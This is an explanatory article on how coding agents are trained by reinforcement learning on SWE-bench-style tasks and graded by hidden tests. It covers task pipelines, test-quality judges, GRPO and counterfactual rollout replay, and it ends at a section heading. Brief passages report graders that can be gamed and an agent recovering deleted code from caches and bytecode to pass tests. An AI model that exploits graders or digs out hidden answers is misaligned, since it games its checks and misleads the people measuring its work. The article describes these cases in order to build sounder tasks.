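# Training coding agents by reinforcement learning, and why they are hard to evaluate on complex codebases

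## What a coding agent does and how its work is scored

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files and run programs, over many steps and with little human help. Someone describes a bug or a missing feature, and the agent searches the code, edits it, tests the result and returns its changes. Commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex work this way. Companies that develop language models publish coding scores with most major releases.

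Coding agents' scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. The best-known coding benchmarks decide success by running automated tests. Developers increasingly use the same kinds of tasks and tests to train agents by reinforcement learning. In both uses, how much anyone should trust the result depends on exactly what the tests check.

### One task, from issue to score

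SymPy is an open-source algebra program written in Python. Its developers keep its files, and the history of changes to them, in a repository on the code-hosting website GitHub. In *SWE-bench*, the paper that set the pattern for this kind of benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 files and 678,000 lines of code in the average SymPy task.

A GitHub issue is a ticket that reports a bug or requests a feature. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one as an example of a good task. The issue, only a few lines long, reports that the SymPy function `kernS` crashes when called on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code uses a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value.

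A developer then wrote a fix and submitted it as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. The pull request repaired the function and added a test, a short piece of code that runs other code and checks the result. The new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. Programmers record changes like these as a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The developer's repair, without the tests, is called the reference patch, or gold patch.

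To turn this history into a task, the benchmark's builders restore the repository to its state just before the fix. They keep the issue text and set aside the reference patch and the new test. The old code also needs the right version of Python and of every library it depends on, so current benchmarks put each task in a container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same on any machine. Running these containers takes some hardware. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which used a later benchmark of 731 tasks, the Center for AI Safety built one container for each task from 2.3 terabytes of stored images. Each container had 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, and the agent had 100 minutes to finish.

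The model can only produce text, so it needs a scaffold, a program that supplies its instructions and tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. Scaffolds can be very small. The SWE-bench website describes mini-SWE-agent as 100 lines of Python. It gives the model one tool, the command line. The model writes a command, such as a search for `kernS`. The scaffold runs the command inside the container and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another command. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the work into reading the issue, exploring the code, locating the bug, implementing a fix and verifying it. For the SymPy bug, that would mean finding the function, finding the path through it on which `kern` never receives a value, changing a few lines and running the example from the issue again.

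A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first command to the submitted patch. Rollouts are long even for modest bugs. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reports in its *SWE-bench Verified* that Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.09 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and nearly ten minutes per task.

Grading starts from a clean copy of the old code. In Jimenez and colleagues' procedure, the grader installs the project, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files that the pull request touched. If the patch will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the score is zero. Otherwise the grader checks the results against two lists of tests, which the benchmark's builders made by running the same tests with and without the reference patch. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the reference patch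 and passed after it, so they check the requested behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check that nothing else broke.

In SWE-bench, the agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but it does not see the tests. A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. Leaderboards show each agent's resolved rate, the percentage of tasks it resolves.

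The agent cannot read the tests that came with the human fix, but it can run the tests already in the repository and write new ones. The grader does not compare the agent's patch with the reference patch, so a very different repair earns full credit if it passes the tests. Because the grader runs only the test files that the pull request touched, a patch could break a distant part of the project and still count as resolved.

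### How one failing test turns a fix into a zero

For example, an invented library has a function, `parse_duration`, that converts text to a number of seconds. It accepts strings like `"45s"` and raises an error for anything else. Someone files an issue requesting support for minutes and hours, with `"5m"` and `"1h30m"` as examples. The agent rewrites the function to find every number followed by h, m or s, convert each to seconds and add them up.

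| Hidden test | Kind | Old code | Reference patch | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"5m"` gives 300 | fail-to-pass | fails | passes | passes |
| `"1h30m"` gives 5400 | fail-to-pass | fails | passes | passes |
| `"45s"` gives 45 | pass-to-pass | passes | passes | passes |
| `"10x"` raises an error | pass-to-pass | passes | passes | fails |

Both requested features work. But the new code finds no number with a supported unit in `"10x"`, so it returns a sum of 0, where the old code raised an error. Each result counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the score is the product of the four results. This patch therefore scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, the same as an empty patch, although the average of its results is 0.75.

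That scoring is harsh but not unreasonable in this case, because a program that silently reads nonsense as zero seconds can do more damage than one that stops with an error. But the same scoring gives a correct solution no credit when the failing test is itself wrong.

Jimenez and colleagues named the ways a patch can fall short. A "Breaking Resolved" patch fixes the issue but breaks something that used to work. A "Partially Resolved" patch keeps old behaviour intact but passes only some of the fail-to-pass tests. Other labels cover patches that change nothing the tests can detect and patches that only make matters worse. All of these patches score zero. Most of the unsuccessful patches from 2023 models did not pass a single fail-to-pass test.

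In one SWE-bench task, a model's patch broke behavior that had worked before. The task came from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, and concerned how a section is formatted when a particular setting is on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark, found the right function in the file and edited it. But its patch formatted the section as if the setting were always on, whereas the reference patch checked the setting first. One of the tests ran with the setting off, so the patch failed it and the task was marked unresolved. The typical SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most of the tests check that existing behavior still works.

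### The same result as exam mark and as reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a grader that can score a very large number of attempts without a person reading each one, which a test suite can do. It doesn't require a model answer to copy, because any patch that passes the tests is acceptable. The resulting score, a 1 or a 0, can be averaged with results on other tasks to evaluate the model, or used as the reward to train it. A faulty test makes an evaluation miscount one result, and in training it also pushes the model towards whatever passed.

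Jimenez and colleagues trained an earlier model, SWE-Llama, by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They collected 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other repositories and trained the model to write the human patch, which required no tests. This kind of training data contains finished repairs but not the searching that led to them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, reinforcement learning on SWE-bench-style tasks adds practice in exploration and planning, on top of writing code.

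### From function puzzles to whole repositories

Tests became the standard way to grade code-writing models before there were agents. Until 2021, researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, which penalises a correct program that looks different. That year, Mark Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written puzzles, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each puzzle, the model wrote one Python function from a description and succeeded if the function passed the unit tests. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per puzzle and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With c correct samples out of n, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one attempt this is c/n, and pass@1 remains the usual figure for agents.

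A function puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but in a real project most of the difficulty may be finding the right twenty lines among several hundred thousand. SWE-bench began testing this in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files, then ran the code and discarded every candidate without a fail-to-pass test. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django. On average, the reference patch changed 33 lines in 1.7 files.

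The best model in that paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. A search program picked out some files, often missing the ones that needed editing, and the model had to write the patch in one attempt rather than work as an agent. When given exactly the files that the human had edited, Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8%. Scaffolds with tools soon did better, and by August 2024 the top agents scored 20%.

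Some of the remaining failures occurred because the tasks were close to impossible as written. OpenAI, working with SWE-bench's creators, had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task on whether the issue said clearly enough what to do and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of the three reported a serious problem, and 68.3% were removed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the tasks that were left. The annotators judged that 196 of these would take a developer under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

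Scores on Verified have since come close to 100%. The best score was 80.9% in February 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked answers. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% (485 of 500 tasks) and two other models above 96%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

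The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro as the intended successor (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Deng and colleagues objected that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks needed a change of only one or two lines. They excluded trivial edits, and their reference patches average 107 lines across 4.1 files. Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript; 276 from private code bought from start-ups; and 858 held back to check later whether models have become too closely fitted to the public set. The scoring rule is the same, but people rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements, along with any function or class names the tests depend on. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this measures how well an agent carries out a well-specified change, and doesn't show much about whether it can interpret a vague request.

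Current scores on Pro vary widely depending on who ran the tests. At launch the best models scored about 23% on the public tasks. On the leaderboard that accompanies Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 61.5%, give or take 3 points, but several of the newest flagship models are missing. Scores from other runs are much higher. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also judges about 30% of the tasks broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark. The highest reported score is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, took this figure from a collection of developers' self-reported results, so it deserves some caution. It is also not comparable with the 61.5%, since developers choose their own scaffolds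 for such runs. Morph also reports that on 22 September Scale released a second version of Pro, with a validated public set of 642 tasks.

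## How repositories are turned into training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs far more tasks than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection started with several million candidate tasks in coding, mathematics and other fields, and kept nearly one million to train its model Beam. That is too many to build or check by hand, so developers have language models do most of the building and checking. The steps are largely those used to create SWE-bench.

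### From pull request to runnable task

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one such pipeline in detail. It starts with pull requests that link to an issue. A language model splits each one into a fix patch, which changes the software, and a test patch, which changes the tests. The pipeline discards pull requests that have no tests or overlap with known benchmarks. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder rule that counts any file with "test" or "e2e" in its name as a test file. This takes little compute to run on millions of pull requests, but it misses tests written inside ordinary source files, which some languages allow, so a later step flags the tasks where this happened.

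Next, the pipeline restores the code to its state before the fix and adds the test patch. A building agent then has to get the project running inside a container. Chen and colleagues' agent, which is based on mini-SWE-agent, installs packages, reads the error messages and tries again. Reflection's agent also reads the configuration files that the project's own servers use to build and test the code.

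Rebuilding old software often fails. In SWE-rebench V2, a single attempt worked for only about 20% of repositories. Typical causes of failure were the wrong language version, a missing system library or a dependency on a package from a private server. On 103 repositories with known working setups, the best configuration's success rate rose from 27.1% with one attempt to 62.7% within ten.

The agent also writes the grader, a script called `evaluation.sh`. It reports success or failure through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, so the same pipeline can handle Python, Rust or C++. The script can run the tests from the pull request, but if those are hard to run on their own, the agent may write a new test instead.

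The pipeline then runs the grader on both versions of the code. The grader must fail on the old code and pass once the fix patch is applied. Chen and colleagues gave the agent one command to apply the fix and another to undo it, so it could check its script and write another if the check failed. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

An agent can satisfy that check without testing the code's behavior. For the `kernS` bug in SymPy, a script could search the source file for a line that the fix adds. It would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, but it would reject any repair with different wording and accept a broken patch that happened to contain the line. Chen and colleagues show such a script, written by an agent for a Scala project. In their pipeline, a language model reads each script while the agent is still working and rejects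 those that only match text. On 320 test pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the old code from the new in 85.0% of cases, but excluding text-matching scripts lowered the figure to 77.8%.

Some graders work once and then fail in training. To catch them, Reflection sends each task through the same submission and grading path that training uses, under the same resource limits. Badertdinov and colleagues run each task three times and drop it if any test result changes between runs.

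### How many pull requests survive

Badertdinov and colleagues report how many pull requests remained after each step of their pipeline:

| Requirement | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None (all pull requests collected) | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Links to an issue | 805,598 |
| Repository has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 |
| Environment works, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
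| Language models judge the issue clear | 33,049 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 |

Chen and colleagues got far more tasks from a similar starting point. They selected about a million candidates from 33.3 million pull requests and turned 75.9% of the candidates into tasks. Another 90,571 tasks came from pull requests with no linked issue, for a total of 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories.

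SWE-rebench V2 kept only about 7% at the building step. Differences between the two pipelines probably explain much of the gap. SWE-rebench V2 worked out one setup per repository, in a single attempt, and reused it for all of that repository's tasks. It also ran each project's full test suite. Chen and colleagues' agent builds a separate environment for each pull request and may write its own test, so some of the graders in their larger dataset contain tests that no human developer wrote.

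Earlier datasets were much smaller. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced the first training environment to combine real GitHub issues with installed dependencies and runnable tests. SWE-Gym has about 2,400 tasks from 11 repositories. The commonly used subset of R2E-Gym (2025) has about 4,600 tasks from 10 repositories. So few repositories give a model little variety, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) criticizes SWE-Gym for this. That paper's dataset, Scale-SWE, draws on 5,200 repositories.

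SWE-rebench V2 covers 20 programming languages and 3,617 repositories. The release also includes more than 120,000 further tasks from pull requests that had no linked issue. A language model wrote the descriptions for these tasks from each pull request's text and patch, which risks giving away the answer. Badertdinov and colleagues had another model check 509 of these descriptions. It found that 23.0% contained implementation details missing from the reference description and 2.4% revealed the solution outright. Reflection built Beam's initial pool from all four of these datasets, vendor tasks, and tasks from its own pipeline.

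### Making tasks by breaking or removing code

Pipelines based on pull requests have to rebuild old environments. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead first gets the current version of a project running and then puts bugs into it. Any bug that makes a passing test fail becomes a task, with the original code as the reference solution. The bugs come from a language model that rewrites functions, from mechanical edits such as deleting a condition, and from undoing past pull requests.

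This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories for about $1,360 and 20 hours of one person's work. Tasks from the same repository share a container, so they fit into 295 gigabytes, whereas SWE-Gym needs 6 terabytes. But the median bug changed only five lines, and some kinds of bug were more useful for training than others. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on successful solutions to each kind. The model resolved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on bugs made by undoing pull requests, but only 5.7% after training on bugs that a language model had inserted on request. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make artificial bugs more realistic by training a model to insert them, using real bug fixes in reverse.

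Small bugs become less useful as training tasks as models improve. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that its coding model began to get most of its training problems right, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous model. One of its methods was to delete a feature from a working project and have the model rebuild it.

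Reflection makes tasks this way too. An agent reads a project's documentation and code, picks a substantial feature, and removes it along with its tests. In a hypothetical task-management program, for example, the agent might remove the option to export a list as a spreadsheet by deleting the button, the server code behind it, and the function that writes the file. The task is to rebuild the export, and hidden tests check whether it works. The project's remaining tests must still pass after the removal. The hidden tests must fail without the feature and pass when the pipeline restores the original code.

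The main advantage of feature removal is that it produces larger tasks. Reflection used it to get changes that span several files and subsystems. Because the feature already exists and works, nobody needs to have submitted it as a single pull request, and the repository already contains a complete reference solution.

Removing the feature completely is the difficult part. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which builds tasks from web applications, forbids the agent removing the feature from taking shortcuts such as switching off a setting or adding an early exit to a function. If changing one line back would restore the feature, the agent has to delete more. *FeatureBench* (2026) has human experts check that each removed function has kept only its name, inputs, documentation and the minimum needed for tests to call it. The experts also search the rest of the code for leftover definitions.

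Copies of deleted code can also survive outside the source code. Cursor reports that its model once found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file format, and recovered a deleted function's name and inputs. In another case, the model decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct a third-party interface. Reflection therefore rebuilds generated files after removing code and scans the container for surviving copies of the code or tests. It also checks the task description for leaked details and has other agents try to recover the deleted material and use it to pass the tests.

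### Tasks that run but are still bad

The check on the old and new code compares the grader only with the reference patch, so a task can pass even if nobody could work out from its description what the tests require. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) gives several examples. One task's full description was "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for bitwise AND, an unrelated operator. Another description referred to comments in a private Slack channel. A third task asked for code to delete a dataset, and its test required an exact output message that included a spelling mistake. In a fourth, the issue described an import that failed when an optional package was missing, but the tests checked plasma physics calculations.

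Tests that demand too much reject correct solutions (false rejections), and tests that demand too little accept wrong ones (false acceptances).

Reflection looks for both problems in several rounds. In the first, language models read the description, reference patch, tests and test command, looking for descriptions that give away the solution, tests that check nothing meaningful and commands that hide failures. Another model rewrites the descriptions it can repair. The second round is stricter, and its judges do not see the reference patch, because a vague description may seem clear to someone who knows the answer. They assess whether the solver could work out every tested requirement, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. Three separate model calls assess each question, and a single negative verdict removes the task.

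In the last round, agents run code. One of them, Reflection's ambiguity judge, looks for tests that enforce requirements the solver could not have known. Suppose the issue for the invented `parse_duration` function asks for support for minutes and hours but doesn't mention decimals, and a hidden test requires `"1.5h"` to raise an error. The judge would first search the documentation and surrounding code for a rule about decimals. If it found none, it could write a version that accepts them and run the hidden tests on it, to show that the grader rejects a reasonable solution.

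The verifier-strength judge looks for the opposite fault, tests that an incomplete solution could pass. Before seeing the hidden tests, it lists what the description and the existing code require. For `parse_duration`, the list would include minutes, hours, combinations of the two and errors for invalid input. For each requirement, it then checks which test would fail if a solution ignored it. If no test covered combinations, the judge could write a version that handles `"5m"` but not `"1h30m"` and see whether it passes the tests. Such a loophole counts only if a solver could find it without seeing the hidden tests. Reflection gives no error rates for either judge.

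The Qwen team did check its judge against human annotations. This judge is also an agent that can read files and run commands in the task's container. It decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it, and its verdict comes from a vote across several runs. In the table below, precision is the share of judge-approved tasks that people also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the judge also approved.

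| Judge (Qwen-Max, three votes) | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Tests match instruction: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With examples and the reference patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The judge is good at recognising clear instructions but noticeably worse at telling whether the tests match them, which requires working out what the tests cover. Even with the reference patch, about a quarter of the tasks it approved as having matching tests did not have them. The set of annotated tasks also seems small. The recall figures are consistent with 77 tasks with clear instructions and 47 with matching tests, so the rows differ by only a few tasks.

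Judges that cannot run code may miss many unclear issues. Badertdinov and colleagues asked language models to find such issues from the issue text, the reference patch and the tests. Measured against the strict human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified, the prompt they chose had a precision of 0.83 but a recall of 0.10, so it missed about nine in ten of the unclear issues. Their pipeline catches some of these by letting any one of three models veto a task.

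Even an imperfect filter seems to help training. The Qwen team trained a version of its Qwen-Turbo model by reinforcement learning with and without its quality filter. The training curves show better results with the filter on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same results on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison is useful because many pipelines, including that of Badertdinov and colleagues, filter their tasks without testing whether it improves the trained model. Badertdinov and colleagues leave that test to future work. The gain may not come entirely from more accurate rewards, because the filter also removes many tasks that the model never solves, so more of the training goes to tasks it can learn from.

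### What to do with tasks that no model solves

A model learns little from a task if all its attempts fail, because no attempt stands out as better than the others. Chen and colleagues therefore have the model try each task before reinforcement learning begins, and drop the ones that are too hard or too easy for it. Many of the hardest tasks are broken. When the Qwen team grouped tasks by how often a model solved them, the never-solved group had a much larger share of defective tasks than the others. In a SWE-rebench V2 sample with similar languages and patch sizes, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the tasks labelled clean within three attempts, but only 4% of those with a suspected defect.

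Reflection discards tasks done entirely on the command line if a strong model fails to solve them within a fixed number of attempts. It acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task is impossible, and treats the rule as a practical compromise. Discarding impossible tasks saves computing time and removes an incentive to cheat, since exploiting the grader may be the only way to score on them.

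Discarding every task that a model fails on all its attempts also removes some tasks that are sound but hard. Suppose a pool contains 100 broken tasks that no model can solve and 200 sound ones that a model solves 10% of the time. The model will fail a sound task eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so a rule based on eight attempts would discard all the broken tasks and about 86 of the sound ones. With 32 attempts, the rule would discard only about seven sound tasks but would need up to four times as many rollouts. More attempts do not help with sound tasks that the model has no chance of solving, and the model may have the most to learn from these.

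The rule can also keep bad tasks. If a task's tests are too loose, a model may pass them with an incomplete solution, which makes the task look solvable and sound.

For its repository tasks, Reflection also has judges examine groups of rollouts that all failed. The judges try to determine whether the task is hard, the description is missing something, the environment is broken or the grader made a mistake. This takes more work than counting failures, but it can keep a good task from being discarded. The reference patch already passes the tests, so the judges mainly need to determine whether a solver could have found a passing solution from the description and the code.

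Developers can also hold back a sound task until the model is ready for it. Reflection introduced a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through Beam's training run.

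## How test results train the agent

Once a task has a working container and a grader, the current model makes several attempts at it, each on a fresh copy of the repository. The test results are the rewards used to update the model, which then attempts the next tasks.

The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens. One attempt at the invented `parse_duration` task might start by searching for the function's name, and another by reading the existing tests. Training depends on this variety because it can only compare choices the model sometimes makes.

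### Comparing attempts at the same task

A pass means more on a task that the model usually fails than on one that it nearly always solves. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, therefore compares each rollout with the others in its group, meaning the rollouts of the same task. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, used it to train an Nvidia model. Rollout i, with reward r_i, gets an advantage A_i:

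A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts pass and get a reward of 1, while the other six fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then pushes up the probability of every token the model wrote in the passing rollouts and pushes down the probability of those it wrote in the failing ones. The larger the advantage in absolute value, the stronger the push. Tokens from command output are left out of the update because the model didn't write them.

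| Rollouts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare results, such as the only success on a hard task. Some versions skip this step, which would make the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25.

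When all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software has to set the advantages to zero or skip the group.) The model learns nothing from these rollouts, even though they used computing time.

Groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails are common on real tasks. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a model trained with GRPO eight times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 18.7% of the tasks in all eight runs and 46.2% in none. Only the remaining 35% or so would have given a group with both passes and failures.

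Larger groups help with hard tasks. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of 8 contains at least one success about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time. Yang and colleagues used 64 rollouts per task for their software training. Before this training, they had an intermediate version of the model try each task 16 times, then removed the tasks it always solved and a random 90% of those it never solved.

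The reward can include more than the test result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a reward with a penalty for longer solutions. This penalty makes rewards differ within a group even when every rollout passes, but all the model can learn from those differences is to be brief.

### One result for a whole attempt

Yang and colleagues allowed the agent up to 200 turns per rollout, and each turn could be a search, an edit or a test run. At the end, the tests return a single 1 or 0 for the whole rollout. GRPO then gives every action in the rollout the same advantage, so it doesn't separate the actions that deserve credit from those that deserve blame. Working out which are which is called credit assignment.

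The agent that added support for minutes and hours to `parse_duration` found the right function and wrote a correct conversion, but it also made the function accept `"10x"`. The patch fails the hidden tests, so training discourages the search and the conversion along with the mistake. When a rollout passes, training also encourages any unnecessary steps the agent took.

With enough rollouts, these errors tend to average out. If finding the right function makes success more likely, the search that finds it will appear more often in passing rollouts than in failing ones, and its probability will rise overall. But generating many rollouts takes up most of the computing time in training. In Li and colleagues' ordinary GRPO run, rollouts took 164 of the 188 H100-hours, and updating the model took the other 24. (An H100-hour is one hour of computing on an H100, an Nvidia processor for AI.)

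### Going back to try a different action

Counterfactual Rollout Replay (Li et al., September 2026) uses the ability to save a repository's exact state in the middle of an attempt and return to it later, an advantage software has over many other settings for reinforcement learning. This makes it possible to test what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

The method starts from an ordinary rollout and picks up to four of its steps. It favours steps where the model was uncertain what to do and steps that change something, so an edit ranks above reading a file. For each chosen step, it restores the saved state, has the model take a different action and lets it continue to the end. The tests then grade this second attempt. The advantage of the original action is the original reward minus the reward of the alternative:

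A_t = R(original) − R(alternative)

The result is 1, 0 or −1. All other steps keep their ordinary advantage, the reward minus the group mean. The alternative attempt serves only as a comparison, and the model trains on the original rollout.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent had to fix a numerical precision problem. It read the test file at turn 3, found the relevant tolerance there, and wrote a patch that passed. When it instead opened the documentation at turn 3, it never found the right tolerance and failed. Reading the test file therefore got an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1. In another example, an edit at turn 6 contained a typo in an error message, and the patch failed. An alternative edit with the right message passed, so the original edit got an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1.

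A single comparison is still unreliable, because the results of both attempts also depend on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the agent would succeed 60% of the time after reading the test file and 40% of the time after opening the documentation. One pair of attempts would favour the test file 36% of the time, favour the documentation 16% of the time and show no difference 48% of the time. Over many pairs, the average would be 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, which is the true difference. Li and colleagues prove that the comparison is correct on average for a step fixed in advance. In practice, their method uses the whole rollout to choose its steps, so it gives some kinds of step more weight than others.

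They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 3,472 tasks. The method did better than ordinary GRPO on SWE-bench Verified and on two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GRPO | Counterfactual Rollout Replay |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| SWE-bench Live | 31.1% | 35.9% |
| SWE-rebench (held-out tasks) | 27.9% | 32.6% |

These runs used the same number of ordinary rollouts, 24,000, but the extra attempts increased the computing time from 188 to 321 H100-hours. Li and colleagues therefore also ran GRPO for as long as their own method, about 40 hours on eight processors. GRPO completed 37,824 rollouts in that time but reached only 36.7%. This comparison is more convincing because it shows that the improvement did not come simply from more computing.

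They also checked whether the gain came only from finding better attempts. In this test, a successful alternative replaced a failed original in the training data, and the agent was then trained with ordinary GRPO. With 48 H100-hours per run, this reached 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for plain GRPO and 36.2% for the full method. The gain could also have come from many of the alternatives being invalid commands, which would make the original action look good. About 12% were invalid, but filtering out malformed commands left the score almost unchanged, at 36.4%.

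It is less clear what the model learned to do better. It left an incomplete fix on 14% of all tasks, compared with 25% for GRPO, and broke existing behaviour on 7%, compared with 12%. It edited the wrong place about as often as before, despite the example of the test file. But the program that sorted the failures could not classify those on about 11% of tasks for the new method, while it classified all of them for GRPO. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be incomplete fixes and broken behaviour that the program failed to classify.

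The method is only worthwhile if returning to a saved state is fast. For a batch of 64 rollouts, restoring the saved states took 36 seconds, longer than the 28 seconds the model needed to continue from them. Li and colleagues simulated slower systems with a fixed budget of 48 H100-hours. When restoring and replaying took twice as long, the method's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4, and when they took four times as long, it disappeared. These figures come from one training run each.

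Restoring the files is also useless if the same tests give different results the second time. Li and colleagues ran each reference patch three times and dropped 6.8% of the SWE-Gym tasks and 9.4% of the SWE-rebench tasks because the results varied. They also froze the versions of downloadable packages and recorded responses from websites, so that later attempts would receive the same packages and responses. The experiments do not cover large projects with slow builds and many outside services, where restoring files and repeating results would be harder.

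### Slow attempts and outdated models

Training on repositories involves a lot of waiting. In Li and colleagues' GRPO run, starting environments, queueing, retries and similar work made the run more than twice as long as the rollouts, tests and updates alone would have taken. Tests can also be slow, even when there is no large project to build. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on programming-contest problems, each update required running 2,048 programs, which took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores.

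Rollouts also vary widely in length. During Beam's training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. In roughly one in five updates, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. If the system waited for the slowest rollout each time, most of the hardware would be idle for most of the day.

Reflection avoided this with asynchronous training, generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time. One group of machines kept producing rollouts, up to 110,000 at once, while another trained on the finished ones and sent out new parameters after every update. Rollouts in progress continued with the new parameters, so the model that finished a long attempt could be several versions newer than the one that started it.

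The disadvantage is that the training data is always slightly out of date. A failed action reflects the version of the model that took it, and the current version might have handled the rest of the task better. In Beam's run, the tokens used for training were five versions old on average. GRPO adds to the delay because it can't compare a group until enough of its rollouts have finished. Differences in age between rollouts of the same task were the largest source of outdated data.

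Li and colleagues' procedure limits the damage by comparing an action's current probability with its probability when the model took it. Once the probability of a good action has risen by 20%, the procedure stops pushing it higher, and it applies a similar limit to bad actions. Reflection sets a deadline for each kind of task and discards rollouts that exceed it. This keeps the data fresher but may discard some slow attempts that would have succeeded.

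The software itself is another source of error. Beam sends each token through only a small part of its network, and tiny numerical differences between the generating and training machines can change which part. Reflection recorded which part was used during generation and used the same one during training, which, together with other measures, kept the mismatch small. Right after a restart, when every rollout came from the current model, the typical difference between the generating and training machines' probabilities was 0.000087, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure. During normal running it was 0.00022, and training remained stable.

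Yang and colleagues chose the opposite approach. They complete a batch of rollouts and make a single update before generating new ones. They report that this made training more stable and accurate. However, each update has to wait for the slowest rollout.

Training runs vary in size as well as design. One of Yang and colleagues' batches for software tasks contained 16 tasks with 64 rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts for a single update. Reflection reports more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks, roughly 4,000 times as many as in Li and colleagues' main run. That total covers mathematics, science, web search and other work as well as software. It also seems to include trial runs and a later training stage, since the report gives more than 80 million for the twelve main jobs. Reflection used about 10,500 processors, of which about four-fifths generated rollouts and the rest updated the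 model.

### Training without containers

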